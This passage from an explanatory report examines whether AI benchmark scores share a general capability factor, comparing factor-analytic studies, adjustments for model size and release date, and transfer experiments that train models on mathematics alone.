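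| MMLU-Pro | Exams in many subjects | 0.83 |
| τ-bench | Customer-service tasks using software tools | 0.82 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 0.77 |

Even on the benchmark with the lowest loading, the factor accounts for 59% of the variance. Terminal-Bench and τ-bench, the two tests closest to office work, have loadings near the bottom, but the gap is small.

The researchers suspected that standard benchmarks mostly measure the same thing, so they adapted three tests from neuropsychology. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. The second test involves searching boxes without reopening ones already known to be empty, and the third is a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. The researchers ran these tests on only ten models, too few to include the tests in the factor analysis, so they compared the results with each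 model's average on 11 standard benchmarks.

The combined score on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with that average, so together they seem to fit the general factor. The image version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of 0.09. Qwen3-VL-235B, an openly available model, solved 49% of the image puzzles, compared with 28% for GPT-5. But with ten models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the puzzles could be related to the general factor. They correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, but only six models had scores on both.

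By contrast, *From Benchmarks to Skills* found eight factors when it tested 60 models on 44 tasks, including summarising documents, holding conversations, answering medical and legal questions and spotting toxic comments. The number came from applying the Kaiser rule and requiring the factors to account for 85% of the variance. Language models helped to name each factor from the tasks with the highest loadings. The resulting names were general language understanding, fine-grained inference and bias, long-document comprehension, instruction following, specialist knowledge, social and ethical judgment, precision, and graduate-level reasoning.

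Some of the groupings are informative because they link tasks that look very different. For example, a summarisation test and a mathematics test both loaded on precision, perhaps because small errors lower the score on both. Other factors are weakly defined. Nine tasks had loadings of at least 0.78 on general language understanding, whereas none had a loading above 0.38 on social and ethical judgment. A loading of 0.38 means the factor accounts for only 14% of the variance on that task.

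The Kaiser rule is especially lenient for a table of this shape. With 60 models and 44 unrelated tests, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1 by chance, and the largest would be about 3.4. To check that their factors were stable, the researchers removed 30% of the models at random, and all eight factors reappeared with little change. When they extracted only six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared. So the pattern probably doesn't depend on two or three unusual models. The check is weaker evidence that there are exactly eight factors, because a sample that keeps 70% of the models also keeps most of their peculiarities.

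Finding eight factors is compatible with there being a general one, because the analysis assumed that the eight were uncorrelated and so had to divide anything all the tasks had in common among them. When the researchers repeated the analysis with principal components, the two methods agreed well on the strongest overall direction in the data but much less on the others.

They also compared their skill scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Across the 13 models with both kinds of score, the average of the eight skill scores correlated at 0.73 with the ratings. A plain average of the task scores correlated more strongly, at 0.86. The researchers attribute this to a few tasks that happen to resemble what Arena users reward. One question-answering task alone correlated at 0.97. That is a reasonable defence of using skill profiles to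 see how two equally popular models differ, but not a reason to prefer eight scores to one for predicting overall popularity.

### Six structures compared

Hardy and colleagues compared six structures using a later version of the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 4,287 models up to March 2025. The six benchmarks tested broad knowledge, instruction following, hard mathematics, graduate-level science and two kinds of multi-step reasoning. With tens of millions of individual answers, they could fit each structure to many random selections of questions and test how well it predicted answers left out of the fitting.

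| Structure | Misfit to the correlations | Accuracy on held-out answers | Average error on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Hierarchical: a general factor above six abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Six correlated abilities, no general factor | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Bifactor: a general factor plus six unrelated group factors | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
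| Bifactor with correlated group factors | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Lower values are better for misfit and error, and an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures are averages over many runs. Hardy and colleagues also report medians, which are lower, at 0.91 for the bifactor model and 0.87 for the single factor, but rank the structures in much the same order.

A model with six unrelated abilities predicted held-out answers as accurately as the bifactor model did, even though it assumes that skill on one benchmark is unrelated to skill on another. This is probably because an AI system's other answers on the same benchmark contain most of the information needed to predict the held-out ones. Accurate prediction within a benchmark is therefore not evidence for or against a general factor. The evidence for one comes from the correlations between benchmarks, which the model with unrelated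 abilities reproduced worst, with a Tucker-Lewis index of 0.28, compared with 0.69 for a single factor and 0.78 for the bifactor model.

The bifactor model ranked first because it did well on both criteria. Its lead over the hierarchical model was small, however, and both contain a general factor, so the choice between them affects how to describe the skills the general factor doesn't capture more than whether a general factor exists. A single factor also did fairly well alone, reaching 0.90 with one number per AI model, compared with 0.95 for the bifactor model, which uses seven.

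Some abilities were measured much less reliably once the general factor was removed. The reliability of the ability measured by MMLU-Pro fell from 0.69 when it was treated as a separate skill to 0.29 in the bifactor model. For BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 0.62 to 0.25. Reliability fell less for instruction following (0.84 to 0.68) and mathematics (0.83 to 0.62), so this sample gives the strongest evidence for treating those two as distinct skills.

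Models set up to take instructions in a chat format did much better on the leftover factor for instruction following. They tended to do worse on the one for MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over long stories, although that estimate was less stable. The general factor rose steadily with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, but the instruction-following factor changed little.

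Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by the general factor alone. This ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's own. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%. The general factor is therefore a poor guide to which of the best few models is better, though it gives a good rough ordering of thousands of them.

The researchers are cautious about the general factor's exact size. In human data, bifactor models tend to overstate it, and nobody has studied whether they do the same for language models. All six structures also underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related. Some of those links may come from shared quirks in how models answer, such as a preference for one answer format, rather than from ability.

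### A second component among commercial models

Most models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are small open ones, but Epoch AI also collects results for the leading commercial systems. Epoch AI compared benchmarks by rank correlation, which uses each model's position on a benchmark instead of its score and so is less distorted when scores bunch up near the maximum. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A programming test and a mathematics test therefore rank models only a little less similarly than two mathematics tests do.

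The spread of release dates accounts for some of this agreement. One set of results runs from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its scores can more easily diverge from those on the other benchmarks. Epoch AI also required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks, and a correlation based on five models can be far from the true value.

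Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for variation in scores that the general dimension doesn't explain. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first principal component accounted for about half the variance. The benchmarks with the most influence on it, which included tests of science, programming, competition mathematics and games, all had positive weights of similar size.

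If 17 benchmarks all correlated at 0.73, the first component would explain about 75% of the variance, which is noticeably more than half. The narrower range of dates probably explains part of the difference. The benchmarks in the component analysis were also more varied, and included tests of understanding video and using a computer's graphical interface.

The second component was close to parallel analysis's cutoff for keeping a component. It had positive weights for agentic tasks, which require a series of actions, such as office work in a simulated company, using a desktop computer or building a factory in the game *Factorio*. It had negative weights for two tests of visual understanding and the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest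 were all from OpenAI, hence the nickname "Claudiness". The lowest five included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component reflects differences in style between models more than differences in ability.

Epoch AI links the pattern to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding in those years, and takes it as slight evidence that some abilities improve only when a developer works on them separately. The method may have exaggerated the pattern, because Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. If the models most similar to a Claude model are mostly other Claude models, the estimates repeat the family's traits and make it look more distinct than it is.

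### Why the counts differ

| Study | Models | Tests | How it chose the structure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then fit | A general factor and one group factor |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 | Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor |
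| Hardy and colleagues | 4,287 | 6 | Comparison of six structures | A general factor and six group factors |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | Parallel analysis | One component and a borderline second |

A factor can appear only if the models in the sample differ on it. The 2023 study included both instruction-tuned models and models that had only learned to continue text, which helped to separate reasoning from language modelling. All 60 models in *From Benchmarks to Skills* were instruction-tuned, so that difference could not appear there. "Claudiness" can likewise appear only in a sample with several models from Anthropic and several from its competitors. A wide range of ability in the sample strengthens the general factor.

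A factor can also appear only if several tests reflect it. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because four of their tasks measured how well models predicted or judged ordinary text. The ten benchmarks in the neuropsychology paper include no such tasks, and none on ethics or summarising, because the researchers picked well-known measures of intelligence and practical capability. Tests chosen to measure intelligence tend to produce one strong factor. Adding near-duplicate tests can instead create a small separate factor, which is why Ilić and Gignac had to add a special link between their two history exams.

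The stopping rule can change the number of factors found in the same models and tests. To keep an eighth factor in the table of 60 models and 44 tasks, the Kaiser rule requires an eigenvalue of 1, while parallel analysis requires about 1.9. But parallel analysis may be too strict for the table of 156 models and ten benchmarks because the first factor is so large. A second factor would need an eigenvalue of about 1.3, and the eigenvalues of all nine remaining components add up to at most 2.3.

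## What the factor tracks and what it misses

Unlike people, AI models vary in parameter count and release date. The largest model in a benchmark table can have more than a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, and the newest can have come out several years after the oldest. Bigger and newer models tend to score higher on every test, so the general factor could be little more than an indirect measure of size or release date. Researchers check this by adjusting scores for size or release date and testing whether the adjusted scores still correlate across tests.

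### Size and training compute

Scaling laws predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it, mainly compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations in training. A common estimate of compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied scaling laws to the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer built in the same way at different sizes, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

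Within each family, a model's position on the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of its compute (R² above 0.9). Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about the same amount. In simplified form, the relationship is

capability of model m = θf × log(compute of m) + νf

The slope θf and the starting point νf differ between families, so two families can reach different capabilities with the same compute, perhaps because one had better training data. A second equation, the same for every family, links capability to the score on a new task:

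score on the new task = σ(β × capability + α)

In practice Ruan and colleagues used the first three components, so each model had three capability numbers, each with its own weight.

The second equation lets researchers predict strong models' scores from those of weaker models. Ruan and colleagues fitted it to weaker models' results on two collections of agentic tasks, and it closely predicted the scores of GPT-4, which they had left out of the fit. On tasks where they could compare capability with compute, capability predicted stronger models' scores much better. The first component therefore nearly coincides with scale within a family, but across families it also reflects how efficiently each developer turned compute into capability.

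Ryan Kearns removed the effect of size directly in his master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which include spotting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and keeping track of shuffled objects. For each task he fitted an S-curve that predicts a model's score from n, its number of parameters:

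predicted score = c + (1 − c) × σ(α(log n − β))

The constant c is the score from random guessing, β is the task's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with size. He then subtracted each model's predicted score from its actual score.

Model size accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the task. Removing its effect lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48 and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. Size therefore explains some of the positive manifold, but much of it remains. Scale probably explains part of the remainder too, because parameter count doesn't measure how much text a model was trained on.

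The effect of size also changes over time, as developers learn to get more out of small models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore models the score that the best models of a given size and release date can reach. For small models, this ceiling differs from task to task.

### Whether size explains the factor away

Kearns concludes that the general factor is best understood as a proxy for scale, based on a comparison of two five-factor analyses. In an ordinary factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all five. He then fitted what he calls a structured capabilities model, in which size influences every factor and scores follow an S-curve. In that model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, so no single factor dominated.

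This comparison changes both the S-curve and size at once. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-curve but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor had split up even without size, so the S-curve caused the split. Like the ECI's curve, the S-curve stretches differences near the top and bottom of the scale.

The split doesn't rule out a general factor either. The structured model allows its factors to correlate, and the three large ones all rise with model size. A general factor could therefore still exist as the correlation between them, as it could with the three overlapping factors that Burnell and colleagues found. Adding size improved two standard measures that balance a model's fit against its complexity. That is a good reason to include size, but it doesn't show that the general factor is an illusion.

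Kearns also tested how well his model predicts scores on unseen tasks. He held out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the AI models' abilities from the other 18. Using the 80% of AI models that scored lowest on the held-out task, he estimated how those abilities relate to scores on it, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. For comparison, he made the same predictions from principal components, following Ruan and colleagues, and from AI model size alone.

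| Predictor | Average squared error on the strongest models |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 3.56 |
| Five principal components | 1.47 |
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |

The structured model did better than the principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but about 70% of its total advantage came from one task, "temporal sequences". The difference in average error was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). That test does not account for both methods predicting the same tasks. Pairing the errors by task gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

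The two methods differ much less from each other than from model size. A model's results on other tasks predicted its score on a new task far better than its parameter count did, so the factors must contain information that size does not.

### Removing the time trend

Developers rarely publish the size of leading commercial models, so researchers who study these models adjust for release date instead. Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time, using the 19 models with results on all five of his main benchmarks. Scores rose most slowly on MMLU, by 9 percentage points a year, and fastest on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 34. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark.

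After he subtracted these trends, all ten correlations between the benchmarks were still positive. They averaged 0.71, down from about 0.87, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Parallel analysis still supported keeping only the first component.

The two percentages are shares of different totals, so the fall of 13 percentage points understates how much release date matters. Suppose that date accounts for 60% of the variance in each score, which is within the range that Krakauer found. The adjustment removes that 60%, and the first component accounts for 77% of the remaining 40%, or about 31% of the original variance. On these figures, about two thirds of what the benchmarks originally had in common was associated with release date.

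A larger and more recent dataset gives a similar picture with more uncertainty. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyses a leaderboard that Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. Each entry is a configuration, meaning a model at a particular setting for how much it reasons before answering. Of the 421 configurations with enough scores to include, the main analysis uses only the 96 that had results on all 12 benchmarks.

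Zhu extracted three factors and measured the first one's share of the variance that all three explained. Adjusting for date lowered this share from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true effect could be a large fall, no change or a small rise. Before the analysis, Zhu predicted a drop of at least 15 points, and reported the prediction as narrowly missed. Zhu based this threshold on Kearns's change from 72% to 41%, and acknowledges in an appendix having mistaken that change for the effect of removing size.

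The result also depends on which configurations the table includes. When Zhu kept only the best configuration of each model, 89 rows remained, and the share started at 90.2% and fell 24.1 points after date adjustment. A statistic this sensitive to a few rows is a poor guide to the exact size of the date effect. The number of factors was more stable, since parallel analysis kept one factor both before and after the adjustment.

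Zhu also had training compute for 58 of the models. Among these, adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share of variance by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. The second drop can be smaller because adjusting for both removes more of the total variance, and the share is measured against what remains. The smaller drop does not mean that compute strengthens the general factor.

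### Whether the factor has weakened

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. He divided 22 models into four periods and, for each period, analysed the models' scores on four benchmarks. The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
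| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that every developer took the same approach in the second period, training larger models on more data. Developers then began to specialise through reasoning models, tools and extra training on code.

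The drop to 64% is based on only four models. If four models had random scores on four unrelated tests, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average. A correlation of 0.43 between two tests taken by four models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.91 to 0.98. The last row of the table is therefore compatible with both a very strong general factor and none at all. The second eigenvalue, which seemed to hint at a new dimension, should be 1.41 rather than 1.88, because Krakauer's eigenvalues for the separate periods are inflated by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models.

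Even with more models, a narrower range of ability could lower the share without any specialisation. On four tests, shares of 92% and 64% correspond to average correlations of 0.89 and 0.52. Under the assumptions of the earlier bell-curve calculation, the correlation drops from 0.89 to 0.52 if the standard deviation of general ability shrinks to 36% of its earlier value.

The range probably did narrow. Krakauer's scale runs from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models to 100 for the strongest. In the second period, Llama 2 70B Chat scores 0 and GPT-4 scores 58. In the last period, the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 both score 100.

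Krakauer puts more weight on the change between the second and third periods. With five benchmarks and seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. He argues that the time trend cannot explain this drop, since the models within each period were released close together. But a narrower range of ability can explain it regardless of release dates, and the standard deviation of ability would only have to fall by about half. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room for the better models to score above the rest.

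He also ran a cumulative analysis, adding models in order of release and recalculating the components each time. On four benchmarks, the first component's share never fell below 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. Krakauer replies that the early models hide the later decline. This method would indeed be slow to reveal a decline, and it also mixes in the time trend, which keeps the share high.

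Two further signs of change are also weak. Adding DeepSeek V3 to the five-benchmark analysis rotates the first component by 6.4 degrees, which Krakauer calls "the Great Rotation", but the old and new weights still have a cosine similarity of 0.994, so they rank models almost identically. He also reports that the participation ratio rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived, but his eigenvalues for the full set of 19 models give about 1.2.

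Zhu's leaderboard is a better test because it dates from almost two years after the first reasoning models. The average rank correlation across its 12 benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variance. If the general factor had collapsed in late 2024, it probably wouldn't look this strong in mid-2026. A smaller decline is still possible, since these models also vary in release date and ability.

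### What one score leaves out

Krakauer subtracted the general factor, measured as the first component, from scores on his five benchmarks and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another.

The subtraction would produce negative correlations even without any trade-offs. When all the tests have nearly equal weights, as they do here, each model's remainders must sum to roughly zero, so a model that scores above its own overall level on one test has to score below it on others. For k tests, this makes the average correlation between the remainders about −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests.

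Two pairs of tests stand out from that average. After the subtraction, competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) had a correlation of 0.59, and school arithmetic (GSM8K) and short programming exercises (HumanEval) had one of 0.53. The same pairs stand out when Krakauer removes only the time trend, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.90. Even the lowest correlation in that analysis, between school arithmetic and graduate-level science, is 0.47. The tests may therefore form two groups, one of hard reasoning and one of more routine tasks, though scores in both still rise and fall with the general factor.

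For automation, it matters more whether tests of paid work measure something academic tests miss. Four of the 12 benchmarks in Zhu's analysis are economic, meaning they imitate paid work or tasks done with software tools. One is GDPval, in which judges compare two models' attempts at professional tasks. The other three are Terminal-Bench and two tests from the τ-bench family, one of which involves banking procedures.

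The structural test is whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own after date adjustment. They did not, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same one, from 0.50 to 1.01. But a test of broad knowledge also loaded on that factor at 0.69, and a separate set of hard command-line tasks at 0.82, so it was not purely economic.

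The predictive test holds out one economic benchmark and predicts its scores from the other 11. If only one general ability mattered, a plain average of those 11 scores should predict about as well as several factors could. The figures below are averages over the four economic benchmarks, for models that were also held out.

| Predictor | Share of held-out variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% |
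| Average of the other 11 benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other 11 benchmarks | 81% |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 80% |

The largest gap is between the first two rows. A model's average on other tests is a much better predictor of its performance on simulated work than its date and scale are, so the general factor reflects more than those two things.

The gain from 77% to 81% is small but statistically distinguishable from zero. Measured in mean squared error, the gain is 0.037, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.019 to 0.055. These results come from ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. Elastic net, another linear method, gave almost the same gain.

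The gain reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which group models by whether their scores pass certain thresholds. The three factors increased the squared error by 0.23 with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting. Tree methods need a lot of data, and with only 96 configurations they also predicted less accurately than ridge regression from the plain average, which is a reason to trust the linear result more. But the advantage of several factors still depends on the method, which Zhu had not fixed in advance.

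The structural and predictive tests can disagree because a dimension too small to pass parallel analysis can still improve predictions slightly. In Zhu's table, a second factor would need an eigenvalue above 1.57 to pass, and the observed value was 0.91.

Using three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks by slightly more, 0.048 on average, so the improvement is not specific to paid work either. When Zhu held out one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. To show that economic benchmarks contain information of their own, a study would have to hold out all four together or compare them with performance in real jobs.

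### Comparing models released together

Date adjustment removes real progress along with any artefact. Suppose scores on a benchmark rise by 20 points a year, and a model from January 2025 scores 50 while one from January 2026 scores 70. Both are on the trend, so the adjustment gives both a score of zero, whether the newer model is really better or the 20 points came from test questions leaking into its training data. As Zhu points out, release date stands in for everything that arrives with newer models, including better data, algorithms and training methods. The adjustment cannot separate these from one another or from an artefact.

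The adjusted and unadjusted factors therefore have different uses. Someone measuring how far AI has come since 2023 should keep the date-related part, because it contains that progress. It doesn't help someone choose between models released in the same month, who needs to know how scores vary among models of similar age.

A general score is still useful for comparing models of similar age. After adjusting for date, each of Krakauer's five benchmarks remained positively correlated with all the others, so a model that is unusually good for its date on one tends to be unusually good on the rest. But models of similar age usually differ less in general ability, so particular strengths and measurement error account for more of the gap between them. A buyer choosing a bookkeeping model should therefore give more weight to a bookkeeping test when comparing two new models than when comparing a new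 model with one three years older.

*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) examines how well recent models can be told apart, using 44 systems from Epoch AI's table that were too new for the study's language models to have learned about in training. Scores on other benchmarks best predicted which of two systems would do better on a given benchmark, and were right 83% of the time.

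The same study also predicted systems' scores on a benchmark from two general factors, estimated from the systems' other results. Adding a prediction from one of Anthropic's Opus language models, based on the model's prior knowledge of AI systems, reduced the squared error by 42% (90% interval 29% to 52%). The two factors had therefore missed predictable differences between systems. Some of these may be traits of a particular developer's models, like the "Claudiness" that Epoch AI found.

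## Why scores on different tests rise together

Benchmark scores still correlate after researchers remove the effects of model size and release date, so something else must help produce the general factor. The cause matters for automation because, if one ability drives every score, training that makes a model better at AI research should also make it better at accounting. If developers instead improve each skill separately, AI gets better at accounting only when somebody pays for accounting data.

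Psychologists have argued about the cause of the human factor for over a century, and their main explanations suggest where to look in AI.

### Four explanations of the human factor

Spearman thought that every test draws on a single capacity, which he called "mental energy", and that people differ in how much of it they have. Arthur Jensen later suggested that this capacity was processing speed or the efficiency of the nervous system. Krakauer calls the idea of a single capacity psychological g, to distinguish it from psychometric g, the statistical pattern in the scores. In the other three explanations, the pattern is real but a single capacity doesn't cause it.

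In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate in Spearman's pattern without any general factor. He supposed that the mind contains many small elements and that each test uses a random sample of them. Say there are 1,000 elements, and a person's strength in one is unrelated to their strength in any other. A test score is the total strength of the elements the test uses. If each test uses 700 elements, two tests share about 490 (70% of 700). The correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the number each test uses, or 490/700 = 0.70.

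If the tests use different fractions p₁ and p₂ of N elements, the correlation is

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √p₁ × √p₂

Nobody in this example has a general ability, since a person who is strong in one element is no more likely than anyone else to be strong in another. But the correlation between two tests is the product of two numbers, one for each test, as in the single-factor equation. Factor analysis would therefore find a general factor, with a loading of √0.70, or about 0.84, on every test that uses 70% of the elements.

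David Bartholomew and colleagues revived Thomson's model in 2009 as a serious rival to Spearman's. Its weak point is that each test would have to use nearly half of all the elements in the mind to produce the average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 found in people. That seems like a lot for a vocabulary test.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities start out unrelated and strengthen one another as a child develops. A child with a larger vocabulary follows mathematics lessons more easily, and a child who reasons well can guess what new words mean. In a simplified version with two abilities, each one ends up at its own limit, K, plus a fraction m of the other ability:

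x = K₁ + m × y

y = K₂ + m × x

If the two limits are uncorrelated and vary equally across people, the fully developed abilities correlate at 2m/(1 + m²), which is 0.69 when m is 0.4. The general factor then results from development rather than causing it.

The process overlap theory of Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway (2016) is closer to Thomson's but gives a special role to attention and working memory. Nearly every test requires both, along with its own specialised processes, and strength in one process cannot make up for failure in another. For example, a person whose attention fails on 40% of questions can answer at most 60% correctly through skill, whether the subject is vocabulary or geometry.

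All four explanations predict positive correlations between tests, so a positive manifold is not evidence for one over the others.

### How models differ from people

Unlike people, AI models are built partly to score well on tests. Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, and that they optimise for benchmarks they already know. People can also practise for tests, which is why psychologists restrict access to the questions.

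In people, g strongly predicts job performance, education and health. A short test can predict so much because the person taking it has not spent years training on similar questions. A model may have done so, in which case its score is a weaker predictor of how well it does work that nobody trained it for. The correlations between benchmarks also partly reflect which skills developers chose to improve together.

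The AI counterpart of Spearman's single capacity would be something in how models work. Krakauer suggests the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, or their common training task of predicting text, but shared features cannot explain why some models score higher than others. Scale is a better candidate because it varies between models. A larger model trained on more text predicts all kinds of text better, which should help on most tests. The adjusted scores show, however, that scale is only part of the explanation.

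Training text could work more like Thomson's elements. Developers use overlapping collections of internet text, and a model can learn several skills from a single page. A forum thread about a spreadsheet error might contain English, arithmetic, code and bookkeeping. A developer who collects more pages like this, or filters out worse ones, improves the model's skill in all four.

Spending could produce the same pattern even if no skill helped any other. Suppose that richer developers buy more training data for every skill, and that these differences in budget alone give the scores on each test a standard deviation of 10 points. Luck and know-how specific to each test add an independent standard deviation of 6 points. Any two tests then correlate at

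r = 10² / (10² + 6²) = 0.74

That is almost the same as the average of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and improving each one takes completely separate work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

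AI training has produced both narrow and broad abilities. AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, was better than any person at go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict loosely filtered web text and overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether a shared budget or a general ability makes them rise together. If we replaced "budget" with "general ability" in the spending example and kept the same numbers, the tests would still correlate at 0.74. Factor analysis uses only the correlations, so it would give the same result in both cases.

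Burnham takes "Claudiness", the small second component in Epoch AI's data, as slight evidence for the contingent world. He gives more weight to how much developers spend on specialised data, including practice environments for particular industries. This spending is also inconclusive, because developers might buy such data even if training on it improves many other skills.

He suggests building a benchmark of something unusual, keeping it out of training data, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what its developer trained it on. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make exceptions to the general factor seem more common than they are.

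In the contingent world, developers have to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark, so AI keeps improving in every area only while they keep investing. Burnham doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many skills developers can add this way.

Transfer experiments give the most direct evidence for distinguishing the deep world from the contingent world. Researchers train a model in one domain and measure its scores in other domains before and after the training. Because they are comparing two versions of the same model, differences in developers' budgets cannot explain the result. The scores in the other domains should rise in the deep world and stay the same in the contingent world.

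### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems only. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that reach the right answer. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 problems from the same source. The table shows scores before and after training, in per cent.

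| Benchmark | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
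| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

In both studies, the Qwen model also improved at science and programming, though by less than on AIME. The largest gain outside mathematics was the 55 points that Huan and colleagues measured on the planning benchmark. Most of that gain probably comes from how they tested the untrained model, for instance from whether it gave answers in the expected format. Before training, the same model scored 10.7% in their study and 54.3% in the other, but it finished at about 66% in both.

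The Gemma model improved little outside mathematics, but it also improved little at mathematics, so it had few gains that could transfer. Its drop in science is also doubtful, because its average accuracy barely changed, from 39.0% to 38.6%, when Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each science question. Transfer to tool use was more clearly inconsistent. The Qwen model's score fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while the Gemma model's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%.

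Huan and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. The copy's AIME 2024 score rose to 52.0%, nearly as high as with reinforcement learning, but its programming score fell from 29.7% to 21.9% and its instruction-following score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. These results are strong evidence against a purely deep world. If one ability governed every score, two methods that raised mathematics scores by similar amounts should have had similar effects on the other scores.

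Cheng and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the strategies a model tries. Across 240 questions, mathematics training reduced the average number of different strategies the Qwen model used per question from 3.24 to 2.66. A favoured strategy such as binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible answers, can also help with programming, but it can crowd out a strategy that another task needs. The explanation resembles Thomson's theory in that two skills improve together to the extent that they use the same strategies.

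### Training in other domains

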